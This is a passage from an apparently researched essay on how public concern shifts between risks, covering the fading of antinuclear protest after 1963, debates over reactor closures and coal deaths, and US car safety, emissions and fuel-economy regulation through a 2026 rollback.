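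Nuclear strategy, meanwhile, had become a specialty for civilian experts with computers and security clearances. Their main conclusion was the reassuring one that neither side would dare to start a war if each kept enough weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, promoted this doctrine of deterrence widely in the late 1960s. If it was right, a large arsenal could make people safer. Boyer's account has some tension here, because the public can hardly have taken much comfort from theories it barely knew about. McNamara's simple version probably did more to calm people than the experts' calculations.

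Boyer's last explanation is the Vietnam War, together with the New Left, the radical student movement that grew up alongside it. In the talk *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner (2013) also cites the war, which drew activists away, and gives two other causes of the decline: activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning, and the treaty and better Soviet-American relations persuaded people that the crisis was over. Wittner's encyclopedia entry, *Nuclear Protest Movements*, adds that the decline was largely a result of success, because many campaigners had won something and felt free to stop.

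### Reassurance came before Vietnam

American concern about nuclear weapons was already fading before the Vietnam War could have displaced it on a large scale, which helps to separate the treaty's effect from the war's. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote in January 1964 that the "acute concern" of the previous year had not lasted and that the public was looking elsewhere. The Student Peace Union collapsed that spring. The United States did not greatly escalate the war until February 1965, and the first campus teach-in against it was held the following month.

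Early exceptions included a student group at the University of Wisconsin that was founded to oppose nuclear testing but dropped the subject in the fall of 1963 to organize a rally about Vietnam.

*The Nuclear Threat Ignored*, Wittner's chapter on the decline, puts the number of antinuclear marchers at half a million in twenty countries by 1964, up from 200,000 two years earlier. The treaty therefore did not end the movement immediately, and if it had simply reassured people, the marches should have shrunk. The difference from Boyer's account may arise because he studied the United States, while most of the countries with marches were elsewhere. Or committed organizers may have kept the marches going for a year or two after the general public lost interest.

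The best evidence of false reassurance comes from activists. Students for a Democratic Society, the main organization of the New Left, argued in a 1963 manifesto that the Kennedy administration deeply wanted to avoid nuclear war, and it cited the test ban as a sign of this. Although the group was among the government's most suspicious critics, its leaders expected the government's technical experts to keep the arms race under control, so they turned to poverty, civil rights and American intervention abroad.

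Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at MIT, later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster." The campaign had succeeded in linking nuclear war to fallout, which gave people a daily reason to think about nuclear weapons, but this became a weakness once the treaty dealt with the fallout. Just as worry about fallout in milk had raised concern about nuclear war before 1963, relief about fallout seems to have lowered it afterwards.

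### Vietnam displaced the bomb

The evidence of crowding out from 1965 onward is unusually direct, and includes board minutes from SANE, the test-ban group. In July 1966 disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of weapons shared ninth place on a long agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. The board agreed that these issues needed attention but that Vietnam "must receive the major emphasis until the war is ended." Donald Keys, the executive director, wrote that SANE would much rather work on disarmament, but asked whether it had any choice. Keys and the co-chair Norman Cousins resigned in 1967 in a dispute over the group's ties to the radical left. Two years later SANE removed the word "Nuclear" from its name.

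In this case, an immediate harm drew attention away from a larger possible catastrophe. Critics in the AI debate fear the opposite. The Vietnam War was killing thousands of people, and students faced the draft. David Inglis, a physicist who continued to work on disarmament, complained in 1967 that preoccupation with the war stood in the way of making "a far more devastating nuclear war less likely." He later led a splinter group that tried to do the work SANE had given up, but it did not last.

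The New Left had its own reasons for turning away from protest against nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964 Students for a Democratic Society sent organizers into poor neighborhoods, who learned that residents ranked the arms race well below problems such as garbage collection. Some residents were openly hostile to peace propaganda from large outside organizations. The students also disliked SANE's reliance on newspaper advertisements and famous supporters, and its 1960 decision to exclude communists. Boyer therefore thinks that many young radicals would have broken with the older campaign even without Vietnam.

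Protest against nuclear weapons also declined in Britain, which sent no combat troops to Vietnam. Boyer quotes the sociologist Nigel Young, who found that protests against the war overshadowed the British disarmament groups in the mid-1960s. People could evidently move from one cause to another even when the war did not endanger them.

Concern about nuclear weapons stayed low for several years after American troops came home from Vietnam in 1973, which suggests that the war was not the only reason for the decline. A sociologist studying students that year concluded that the atom bomb was a "dead issue," and in 1976 Cousins remarked that hardly anyone talked about nuclear stockpiles anymore. Treaties and détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, probably kept concern low once Vietnam no longer competed for attention.

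*The Nuclear Threat Ignored* credits the disarmament movement with drawing students and women into politics and with developing mass demonstrations and civil disobedience that later protesters used. Todd Gitlin, for example, helped lead a disarmament group at Harvard and then became president of Students for a Democratic Society. But the disarmament campaign lost people and attention to the causes it had helped strengthen, and Wittner finds that these later movements gave it little help in return.

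### Scientists and activists turn to reactors

Some of the people who had worried about weapons began to worry about reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists grew out of a statement that 50 senior faculty members at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology signed in December 1968. The group's *Founding Document* calls the misuse of science "a major threat to the existence of mankind" and criticizes American actions in Vietnam. According to its *History*, the group wanted researchers to turn from military technology to environmental and social problems.

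By early 1972 only the physicist Henry Kendall and a colleague, Daniel Ford, were keeping the group going. They were challenging the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor's core after an accident, and took part in hearings that lasted about two years. In the American Institute of Physics interview *Henry Kendall*, he recalled a continuing interest in the arms race but "no satisfactory opening" for making it a public controversy. He did begin a study of the consequences of nuclear war in those years.

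This is evidence against the idea that concern about reactors had crowded out concern about weapons. The two men could have worked on either, and they chose reactors partly because the public would not listen to them about the bomb. Their group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, returned to weapons when interest revived. Its list of achievements includes teach-ins on nuclear war for 100,000 students and a campaign against weapons in space. Klinger's *UCS Marks 20 Years As Advocate For The Wise Use Of Technology* reported that by its twentieth anniversary the group was organizing campus events about global warming. In 2009 it had 80,000 members and a staff of 130, according to Physics Today's *In profile* (2009), and worked on nuclear arsenals, climate and farming at once.

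Others followed similar routes, including the physicist Frank von Hippel. He left a conventional academic career partly because of the Vietnam War and began work on public policy in 1974 with a study of reactor safety. Princeton University's *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) describes his later career.

Greenpeace, one of the world's best-known environmental groups, began as a protest against an underground nuclear test, a kind the 1963 treaty allowed. In September 1971 a group from Vancouver sailed a fishing boat toward Amchitka, an Alaskan island where the United States planned to explode a hydrogen bomb. They feared an earthquake and a tidal wave as well as radiation. The boat never reached the island, and the test took place that November, but the organization survived and within a few years was confronting whaling ships.

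Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician, shifted between campaigning against nuclear weapons and against nuclear power more than once. She campaigned against French atmospheric tests in 1971 and worked with trade unions in 1975 to explain the medical dangers of uranium mining, according to WGBH. In 1978, by then living in Boston, she helped revive Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that had published work on the medical effects of nuclear war in 1962. A Spanish-language timeline in Medicina Social lists the group among the antinuclear organizations that became less active between 1970 and 1977, as détente, Vietnam and domestic affairs drew attention away.

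The group's revival began with concern about nuclear power. According to a Wikipedia article reproduced on Kris Yotam's wiki, a medical editor had asked Caldicott to write about the dangers of reactors, and the doctors who met to discuss the subject took the old group's name instead of founding a new group. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident gave the group's membership "a dramatic boost," according to the National Library of Medicine's *Biography* of Caldicott. The following year, Caldicott gave up medicine to work full time on preventing nuclear war.

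Opposition to reactors extended well beyond these groups. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader had been organizing critics of nuclear power since 1974, and in 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of a planned plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Many protesters were local residents with no history in the disarmament movement.

### The Freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an expert on defense and disarmament, gave the scattered American peace groups a common demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand became known as the Freeze. Some militant groups disliked that it asked for less than complete disarmament, but it was easy to explain and did not require either side to disarm alone.

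In June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York in what was then the largest demonstration in American history. That fall, voters in nine of the ten states with the Freeze on the ballot approved it, and polls found support of 70% or more. The House of Representatives passed a Freeze resolution, but the Senate rejected one.

Wittner names contamination from nuclear power plants as one cause of the revival of protest against nuclear weapons, along with the end of the Vietnam War and the return of Cold War hostility. The movement against reactors contributed worried people and at least one important organization, but it cannot explain the size of the protests. Wittner attributes their sharp growth after 1980 largely to President Ronald Reagan, whose officials talked loosely about fighting a nuclear war. In Western Europe the cause was clearly military, since the enormous movement there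 opposed a new generation of American and Soviet missiles.

Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, argues that Reagan's 1983 proposal for a defense against missiles undercut the Freeze. The prospect of making missiles harmless reassured people before anyone had built the defense. The Freeze never became American policy, but Wittner credits the movement with pushing Reagan toward negotiations and influencing the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1987 the two leaders agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles.

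Protest then declined again. In an interview with Waging Nonviolence (2017), Wittner gave the familiar reasons of complacency after the treaties and exhaustion after a decade of work. This time the arsenals shrank too, from a peak of about 70,000 warheads worldwide in 1986 to a little over 12,000 at the beginning of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The public responded to agreements that accompanied real reductions in much the same way as it had to an earlier treaty that did not stop the arms race. People seem to have judged the danger by how well the two governments were getting along, and hardly at all by the number of weapons.

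### Did opposition to reactors cost lives?

The strongest charge against the antinuclear movement is that it traded one risk for another. Coal plants harm people in ordinary operation because their smoke contains fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. If protesters stopped reactors and utilities burned coal instead, the movement made the air more dangerous.

Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen made the best-known global estimate in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013). They assumed that without reactors the world would have burned fossil fuels, mostly coal, to produce the same electricity. Their calculation was essentially:

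deaths avoided = nuclear electricity × (deaths per unit from the replacement fuel − deaths per unit from nuclear power)

They used death rates of about 29 per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) for coal, 3 for natural gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear power. From these, they estimated that reactors prevented about 1.84 million deaths from 1971 to 2009. The rates came from European research, and the true rate for coal could be four times higher or lower.

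A large reactor produces roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, replacing that output with coal would cause about 230 deaths a year. Gas would cause a little over 20, and wind power or lower consumption close to zero. Kharecha and Hansen's projections to the middle of this century also depend on the fuel, ranging from 420,000 deaths avoided if nuclear power replaces gas to 7 million if it replaces coal.

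The 1.84 million figure is an estimate of the deaths prevented by reactors that utilities built despite the antinuclear movement, though people sometimes quote it as the movement's death toll. Estimating any harm the movement caused would require knowing how many more reactors would have opened without the protests.

Studies of actual closures can measure what replaced the lost electricity instead of assuming it. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut two large nuclear plants, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah, because of safety problems. Edson Severnini's *Impacts of Nuclear Plant Shutdown on Coal-Fired Power Generation and Infant Health in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s* (2017) compares power generation, air pollution and birth records before and after the closures. Coal plants in the same system replaced most of the lost power, and particle pollution rose around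 them. In the counties where pollution increased most, babies were roughly 130 grams lighter at birth.

This is good evidence that closing a reactor can harm people who live near a coal plant, but weaker evidence that protesters were to blame. Regulators had tightened their inspections after Three Mile Island, and the company shut the plants because it had failed to run them properly. The birth-weight result also depends on a small number of counties, and Severnini concluded only that infant health may have deteriorated.

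The link between opposition and closure is closer in Germany. Its Green Party, which grew partly out of protests against reactors, helped to pass a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. A later government relaxed the timetable, then reversed itself after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied the result in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022). They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from power plants to predict how each plant would have run had the reactors stayed open, then compared the predictions with what happened.

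Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from air pollution deaths. In a 2019 version of their paper, they estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They concluded that the phase-out could be worth its cost only to someone who greatly overestimated the danger of nuclear accidents.

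Japan gradually shut all its reactors after Fukushima. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuel and charged more for electricity. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared changes in regional prices, electricity use and deaths at different temperatures. People used less electricity where prices rose, and more of them died in very cold weather. An earlier version attributed about 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 to higher prices in 21 cities, which contained a little over a quarter of Japan's population. These deaths came from cold homes, so they would be in addition to any caused by dirtier air.

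Defenders of the movement reply that protest did not stop most of the reactors that were never built. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis and less than half as fast afterward, so utilities needed fewer new plants of any kind. Construction costs and interest rates also rose, and companies had canceled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island. On this view, protesters often took credit, and later blame, for decisions that companies would have made anyway for financial reasons.

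The reply is persuasive for many American cancellations, but protest also affected costs. Critics pressed for stricter safety rules, which made reactors slower and more expensive to build, and lawsuits added delay. Some of those rules presumably also prevented accidents, a benefit that a count of deaths from coal leaves out. No one has cleanly divided the cancellations between economics and opposition. Falling demand also doesn't explain why Germany closed reactors that were already running.

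The other dispute is about what would have replaced the reactors. Few opponents of nuclear power asked for more coal. The Union of Concerned Scientists, for example, published a plan for a solar future, but in the 1970s and 1980s most utilities could build or run coal plants far more easily than solar ones. For Germany, the estimates assume that the country would have built the same wind and solar plants with or without the phase-out. If abandoning nuclear power helped win support for renewable energy, Germany might have built fewer of them without the phase-out, and Jarvis and colleagues would have overstated the harm. But if Germany would have built them anyway, it could have used them to close coal plants before reactors.

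## From 1965: car safety, smog and fuel economy

By 1965, most Americans no longer named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem, and car crashes were killing close to 50,000 Americans a year. The campaign for safer cars won a federal law within months, and some of its leaders went on to fight smog and nuclear reactors. The campaign also brought safety into open conflict with clean air and fuel economy, because the same few companies had to pay for padded dashboards, cleaner exhaust and better mileage, often by redesigning the same car.

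### Blaming the driver

Before the mid-1960s, most safety campaigns told people to drive more carefully. Two groups that spread this message were the National Safety Council, a nonprofit founded in 1913 to reduce factory accidents, and the Automotive Safety Foundation, funded by car, tire and oil companies. Their slogan was the "three E's" of engineering, education and enforcement, and engineering usually meant better roads. When President Eisenhower set up a national committee on traffic safety in 1954, its first chairman was Harlow Curtice, the president of General Motors.

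Accident statistics seemed to confirm that drivers were the problem, because police at a crash looked for a violation, such as speeding or running a stop sign, and usually found one. The report form had no place to note that the driver would have survived with a less rigid steering column. Courts also rarely held manufacturers liable for a dangerous design until the 1960s, though they did for mistakes in building a car, according to *Safer Cars*, an account by the law firm Decof.

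Carmakers also believed that safety didn't sell. In 1956 Ford, under Robert McNamara, the future secretary of defense, advertised seat belts and padded dashboards, and Chevrolet outsold it. Many in the industry blamed the safety campaign.

Nader and other critics later treated the focus on drivers as almost a deliberate diversion. The companies benefited from it, but many police chiefs, teachers and insurers promoted it too, and they had some reason to think it worked, since deaths per 100 million miles of driving fell from 8.8 in 1947 to 5.2 in 1961. Whatever the motives, the focus on drivers left vehicle design almost unexamined. In early 1965 no federal agency had general authority to set safety standards for cars sold to the public.

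### The second collision

A few researchers had been asking why some people survived crashes that killed others. Hugh DeHaven, who had barely survived a plane crash while training as a pilot in 1917, studied people who lived through falls from great heights. He concluded that how a body stops matters as much as its speed. In a car crash, the first collision is between the car and whatever it hits, and the second collision, a fraction of a second later, is between the occupant and the inside of the car.

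Suppose a car hits a tree at 30 miles an hour and its front end crumples by two feet. A driver with a seat belt slows down along with the car, over roughly the same two feet. A driver without one keeps moving at 30 miles an hour until something hard gets in the way, such as a steering column that gives by only two inches. The average deceleration is:

deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × stopping distance)

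With the belt, that is about 15 times the acceleration of gravity, which a healthy adult can usually survive. Without it, the same mistake by the driver results in about 180 times the acceleration of gravity.

William Haddon, a physician who had studied accidents for New York State, turned this idea into a scheme for analyzing any injury. He divided a crash into the time before, during and after it, and asked at each stage what people could change about the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. Here is the scheme applied to a tired driver who skids off a wet road at night, hits a tree and lies injured far from a hospital:

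| | Driver | Car | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Rest; training; penalties for speeding | Better tires and brakes | Lighting and a less slippery surface on the curve |
| During the crash | Wearing a seat belt | A steering column that collapses; a padded dashboard | A guardrail, or no tree so close to the road |
| After the crash | First aid from a passerby | Doors that still open; a fuel tank that doesn't leak | A faster ambulance |

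Traditional safety campaigns focused mostly on the top left box. Haddon argued that the other eight offered chances to save the same driver, some of them much more reliable than persuading millions of people never to drive tired. *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004), by Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society, describes how advocates of this approach favored devices that would make up for "irresponsible" behavior. Drivers and designs were rival explanations of the same deaths, so they competed in a different way from two separate risks. A country could work on both, but as long as the driver took the blame, few officials had a reason to look at the car.

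### *Unsafe at Any Speed* and the 1966 law

Ralph Nader, a 31-year-old lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. The book explained the second collision to a general audience and accused carmakers of spending heavily on styling while they ignored what their own engineers knew about injuries. Its first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engine car that Nader considered prone to going out of control. (A federal study in 1972 found that the Corvair handled about as well as comparable cars.)

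Senator Abraham Ribicoff had begun hearings on car safety earlier in 1965, with Nader as an unpaid adviser. At one of them Senator Robert Kennedy got General Motors to admit that it had spent about $1.25 million on safety research in a year when it made $1.7 billion in profit.

The campaign then got its best publicity when reporters revealed that General Motors had hired private detectives, who followed Nader and questioned acquaintances about his personal life. The company's president, James Roche, apologized to Nader before Ribicoff's subcommittee in March 1966, with television cameras present. The book became a bestseller. No one in either house of Congress voted against the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which President Lyndon Johnson signed that September.

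The Act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for every new car. Haddon became the first head of the agency that enforced it, later renamed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The first standards applied to 1968 models and required seat belts, collapsible steering columns and padding. The second collision also became a basis for lawsuits. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes cases since the early 1970s in which people injured in a crash could claim for the additional harm caused by the car's faulty design.

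Critics of the Act think Congress reacted to a temporary problem. Regulation's *Oversteer* (1985) points out that the death rate per mile began to rise after 1961, partly because the first baby boomers were learning to drive, some in very powerful cars. The rise was small, from 5.2 to 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles by 1965. Roads, ambulances and drivers' ages all changed in the following years, so the Act cannot explain all of the later fall in the death rate, to 2.7 by 1983.

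### From car safety to smog and nuclear power

*Unsafe at Any Speed* has a chapter on smog, in which Nader makes much the same argument as he does about crashes. He says the companies had known for years that their products caused harm, could have reduced it, and waited until a government made them act. Readers who accepted this argument about crashes were likely to find it plausible about smog too.

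The safety campaign did not start the movement for clean air, since Southern California had been fighting smog since the 1940s. Los Angeles County officials had already asked the Justice Department to investigate whether carmakers were holding back pollution controls. In January 1969 the department sued the four largest American manufacturers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay the development of these controls. The companies settled that fall without admitting wrongdoing and promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls in the future. Nader was among those who objected, because a settlement meant the public would never see most of the evidence.

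By then he had an organization, the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which opened in Washington in 1969 and recruited students and young lawyers, known as Nader's Raiders, to investigate federal agencies. *Vanishing Air*, published in May 1970 by one of these teams under John Esposito, blamed weak pollution laws partly on Senator Edmund Muskie, who had written most of them. Muskie was a likely candidate for president and valued his reputation as an environmentalist. His subcommittee soon produced a much stronger bill, which required a 90% cut in the main exhaust pollutants by the middle of the decade and also led to a reduction in the lead in gasoline. The bill passed the Senate 73 to 0, and President Richard Nixon signed it as the Clean Air Act of 1970 on December 31.

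*Vanishing Air* probably had some influence on Muskie, but the bill had other causes. Millions of people had taken part in the first Earth Day that April, and Nixon had already proposed strict limits of his own. Nixon expected to face Muskie in the next election, so each had a reason to propose stricter limits than the other.

Nader had sued General Motors for invasion of privacy over its use of detectives, and in August 1970 the company settled for $425,000. The Center for Study of Responsive Law had opened the year before, although popular accounts often say that the settlement founded it. Nader said that what was left after legal costs would go toward monitoring General Motors' record on safety, pollution and the treatment of customers. Money from a dispute over car safety therefore helped to pay for scrutiny of the company's pollution.

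In 1974 Nader started Critical Mass, a campaign against nuclear reactors, with a national conference in Washington. It used methods from the car campaign, including publicity for engineers who disagreed with their employers. The car campaign thus gave other campaigns a leader, some money, a staff of young investigators and a way of arguing.

There is little sign that car safety suffered when Nader moved into new subjects. In 1970 Nader and Consumers Union set up the Center for Auto Safety, whose staff continued to work on cars. Joan Claybrook, who had worked for both Haddon and Nader, ran NHTSA from 1977 to 1981. But Nader was unusually good at raising money and attracting recruits, and a less famous campaigner might not have managed to add causes without dropping any.

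### "Would you guys cool it a little bit?"

Carmakers argued that the rules competed with one another, because each one added to the price of a car and customers would pay only so much. Henry Ford II, the chairman of Ford, and Lee Iacocca, its president, made this case to President Nixon in the Oval Office on April 27, 1971, in a conversation Nixon secretly taped.

Frontline's *Rollover* includes the transcript. Ford predicted that federal requirements would raise prices by $100 to $800 over four years, apart from inflation. The Pinto, the company's cheapest model, cost $1,919, and both men expected its price to rise by about half by the mid-1970s. Iacocca estimated that each car already had $150 of safety equipment and expected airbags to help raise this to about $400. He feared that buyers would turn to Toyota and Datsun. He told Nixon he had been asking transportation officials, "Would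 you guys cool it a little bit? You're gonna break us."

Although their complaint was about the combined cost, the two men concentrated on safety. Ford told Nixon at the start that they had not come to discuss emissions, because the subject was too political and the industry had lost "seventy-three to nothing." Congress had written the deadlines for cleaner exhaust into the Clean Air Act, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency could extend them by only a year. But the airbag rule came from a department that answered to the president. When Nixon asked what authority he had, his adviser John Ehrlichman replied that the department could suspend its order immediately.

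The tape suggests how success on one risk could hurt work on another even if the public cares about both. A company under pressure from several rules will resist the one that is easiest to change. Because the smog law was strong, the safety rules may have become a more attractive target. But Ford would have objected to airbags anyway. It called shoulder belts and headrests a waste of money too, and those had nothing to do with smog.

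Insurance companies wanted stronger bumpers to reduce the cost of repairs after parking-lot accidents. According to Iacocca, federal safety officials disliked this "bumper craze" because work on property damage took effort away from saving lives. Iacocca was not a neutral source, since he opposed the officials' main plan for saving lives.

Nixon saw the two movements as one. He told his visitors that environmentalists and consumer advocates didn't care about clean air or safety: "What they're interested in is destroying the system." Campaigners may sometimes compete for attention, but these two movements had the same opponents, who grouped them together.

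The White House science office tried to add up the costs more systematically. Its 1972 report, *Cumulative Regulatory Effects on the Cost of Automotive Transportation*, known as RECAT, considered emission control, safety, highway design and noise together. This made sense because separate agencies can each impose a reasonable cost without anyone noticing that the total is unreasonable. But reliable numbers were hard to get. In 1974 federal auditors at the General Accounting Office reviewed the safety rules and found that both the costs and the time companies needed were uncertain, and that better accident data were needed.

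The carmakers' prediction about prices was also too simple. A report for the California Air Resources Board examined 1975 and 1979 to 1981, the years when the most expensive emission controls arrived. It found that new car prices did not appear to reflect the full cost of the controls, and that other considerations seemed to affect prices more. If companies absorbed part of the cost, customers had less reason to object to paying for safety as well, but the companies themselves had more reason to object.

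### What was delayed

Three days after the meeting, Ehrlichman telephoned the secretary of transportation, John Volpe, and said Nixon wanted to suspend the airbag order. Volpe thought this was a mistake but agreed to comply. Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002) uses White House papers to show that the original rule would have required airbags or similar protection in cars built after August 15, 1973. The revised rule delayed the requirement until the 1976 models. Executives told the White House privately that the new date was entirely acceptable, but agreed to say in public that they would have preferred a later one.

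The Transportation Department had estimated that airbags would save 600 lives in their first year and 5,500 in the tenth, when nearly every car would have them, at a cost of $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year. Once every car has airbags, the number of lives saved each year is about the same as the number one model year saves before its cars wear out. By the department's figures, leaving airbags out of two model years would eventually lead to around 11,000 more deaths. That is probably too high, since federal officials later credited frontal airbags with saving about 2,800 people in 2017, when almost every car had them and most people also wore seat belts.

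The delay lasted far longer than two years. A federal court found fault with the rule's test dummies in 1972, later administrations postponed the rule again, and the Reagan administration tried to cancel it until the Supreme Court intervened in 1983. Obstruction was only part of the reason. Airbags of the early 1970s were untested in ordinary use, and in the 1990s airbags killed dozens of people, many of them children. But the first postponement had motives besides cost. General Motors and Chrysler had been willing to accept the original rule, according to a White House memo, and Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon wanted an aide to use the Ford meeting to obtain a political contribution.

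Congress finally required airbags in a 1991 law. Frontline reports that, in negotiations over the bill, safety advocates gave up proposed rules on the tendency of sport utility vehicles (SUVs) to roll over in exchange for the airbag requirement. This is a clear case of one remedy for crash deaths crowding out another, although both belonged to the same campaign.

The smog rules were also delayed. In April 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency postponed the 1975 limits for a year, and Congress granted more time after the Arab oil embargo that winter. *Panel in House Sets Compromise On Car Exhaust*, a Wall Street Journal article from Gerald Ford's presidency, reports that the final limits had already been delayed three times. The administration and the three largest carmakers wanted to postpone them again, until the 1982 models. In return, the companies would improve gasoline mileage by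 40% by the end of the decade. A House subcommittee voted to delay the limits until 1980.

This was an explicit offer to trade clean air for fuel. It is less clear whether the two goals conflicted. Early emission controls did make engines burn more gasoline, but most 1975 models had catalytic converters, which cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, so engineers could tune the engine for better mileage again. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Time for a U-Turn* (2017) accuses General Motors of warning officials in Washington about a "fuel penalty" while advertising a solution to the public.

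### Lighter cars

The trade-off between fuel economy and safety has a stronger basis. In December 1975 Congress set corporate average fuel economy (CAFE) standards for the average mileage of each carmaker's new vehicles. NHTSA, which already oversaw crash safety, became responsible for these standards too. Lighter cars need less energy to move, and between 1975 and 1980, as gasoline prices also rose, the average weight of a new vehicle fell from 4,060 pounds to 3,228.

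In a crash between two vehicles, the lighter one undergoes the larger change in speed. If they meet head-on and lock together, then:

change in speed of car A = closing speed × weight of B ÷ (weight of A + weight of B)

Suppose both are traveling at 30 miles an hour, so that they approach each other at 60.

| Weight of car A | Weight of car B | Change in A's speed | Change in B's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
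| 4,000 lb | 4,000 lb | 30 mph | 30 mph |
| 3,000 lb | 4,000 lb | 34 mph | 26 mph |
| 3,000 lb | 3,000 lb | 30 mph | 30 mph |

A driver who changes to a lighter car becomes less safe, and the other driver becomes safer. If everyone changes, both are as safe as before. The formula leaves out a lot, including crashes into trees and walls and the protection that a longer front end gives. But it shows why a study of people in small cars can reach a different conclusion from a study of everyone on the road.

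Robert Crandall and John Graham published the most influential early estimate in 1989. They calculated that the standards had made that year's cars about 500 pounds lighter than they would otherwise have been, and that this would cause 2,200 to 3,900 additional deaths over the cars' first ten years. Sanjana Ahmad and David Greene object in *Effect of Fuel Economy* that the historical data linking weight to deaths covered only four years of the standards, 1978 to 1981. Few of the cars on the road in those years were new enough to have been affected.

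In 2002 a National Research Council committee reached a similar conclusion by a different comparison. According to the Mackinac Center, a free-market policy group, most members agreed that 1,300 to 2,600 more people died in 1993 than would have if cars had kept their 1976 size and weight. Greene was one of two members who dissented. Cars had become smaller partly because gasoline was expensive, although the figure is often quoted as the death toll of the standards.

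Jacobsen (2012), in *Fuel Economy and Safety*, tried to separate the danger of each type of vehicle from the habits of the people who choose it. If reckless people prefer pickups, for example, a simple comparison makes pickups look more dangerous than they are. He estimated that each additional mile per gallon required by the standards would cause 149 more deaths a year. He also found that holding cars and light trucks to a single standard could completely offset the increase in deaths, since companies could no longer comply by making cars smaller while trucks stayed large.

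Bento, Gillingham and Roth (2017), in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion*, concluded that the standards had reduced deaths. They estimated how the standards had changed the distribution of vehicle weights, using data on cars sold from 1954 to 2005, and examined 17 million accident reports from 1989 to 2005, according to The Journalist's Resource. The standards had lowered the average weight, which made crashes less deadly. They had also spread weights further apart, which made crashes deadlier, but this effect was smaller. Kevin Roth told The Columbian that earlier critics had considered a single lighter vehicle, whereas the standards changed "the entire composition of the fleet."

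| Study | Comparison | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crandall and Graham | 1989 cars with and without the standards | 2,200 to 3,900 more over ten years |
| National Research Council majority | Cars in 1993 and cars of 1976 size and weight | 1,300 to 2,600 more in 1993 |
| Jacobsen | Each additional mile per gallon | 149 more a year |
| Bento and colleagues | Weights of all vehicles with and without the standards | Fewer |

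The later studies are more convincing about the standards as a whole because they count the people a heavy vehicle hits as well as the people inside it. In Access Magazine's *Fuel Efficiency Standards*, Jacobsen cites an estimate that taking 1,000 pounds off a car halves its risk of killing someone in another car. But Jacobsen and Bento's team both accounted for other vehicles and still disagreed about whether deaths rose or fell. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that someone buying a small car faces a trade-off, and that the size of the trade-off for the country depends heavily on how the rules treat large vehicles.

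People responsible for both safety and fuel economy had a reason to play down the conflict between them. In 1992 a federal appeals court found that NHTSA had failed to deal honestly with evidence that its mileage standard for 1990 models might cause deaths. The Center for Auto Safety warned in 1972 that the small Volkswagen was dangerous, but later campaigned for tougher mileage standards and argued that good design could make small cars safe. That argument is reasonable, since a small car from 1990 was much safer than one from 1970, but a well-designed large car would generally have protected its occupants even better.

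### Standards based on size

Regulators tried to remove the conflict by changing what the standard measured. Under the old system every company had to reach the same average for its cars, so selling more small ones was an easy way to comply. Since the 2011 models, the target for each vehicle has depended on its footprint, the rectangle between its four tires:

footprint = distance between the axles × distance between the left and right tires

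allowed fuel per mile = c × footprint + d

The regulators choose c and d, and set upper and lower limits on the targets for very small and very large vehicles. With invented figures, a car with a footprint of 40 square feet might have a target of 40 miles per gallon, and one of 50 square feet a target of 33. A company that replaces the larger car with the smaller one now has to meet the higher target, so shrinking its cars does little to help it comply. It can still save fuel by replacing steel with aluminum, which makes a car lighter without reducing the space that absorbs a crash.

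NHTSA judges in its 2025 proposal, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III*, that this change had "some positive effect." But the change left in place the separate, easier standards for light trucks. Carmakers responded to those standards by replacing almost all station wagons, which counted as cars, with minivans and tall crossovers, which could count as trucks. By 2025, 68% of new passenger vehicles met the definition of a light truck. A rule that saves fuel can therefore make the roads more dangerous for people in ordinary cars by encouraging others to drive bigger vehicles.

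### The 2026 rollback

On September 28, 2026, the Trump administration released weaker mileage standards and defended them partly as a safety measure. New vehicles will have to average 34.9 miles per gallon by the 2031 model year, instead of 50.4 under the Biden administration's rules, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation predicts in *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative* that the change will save 1,900 lives and prevent more than 300,000 serious injuries.

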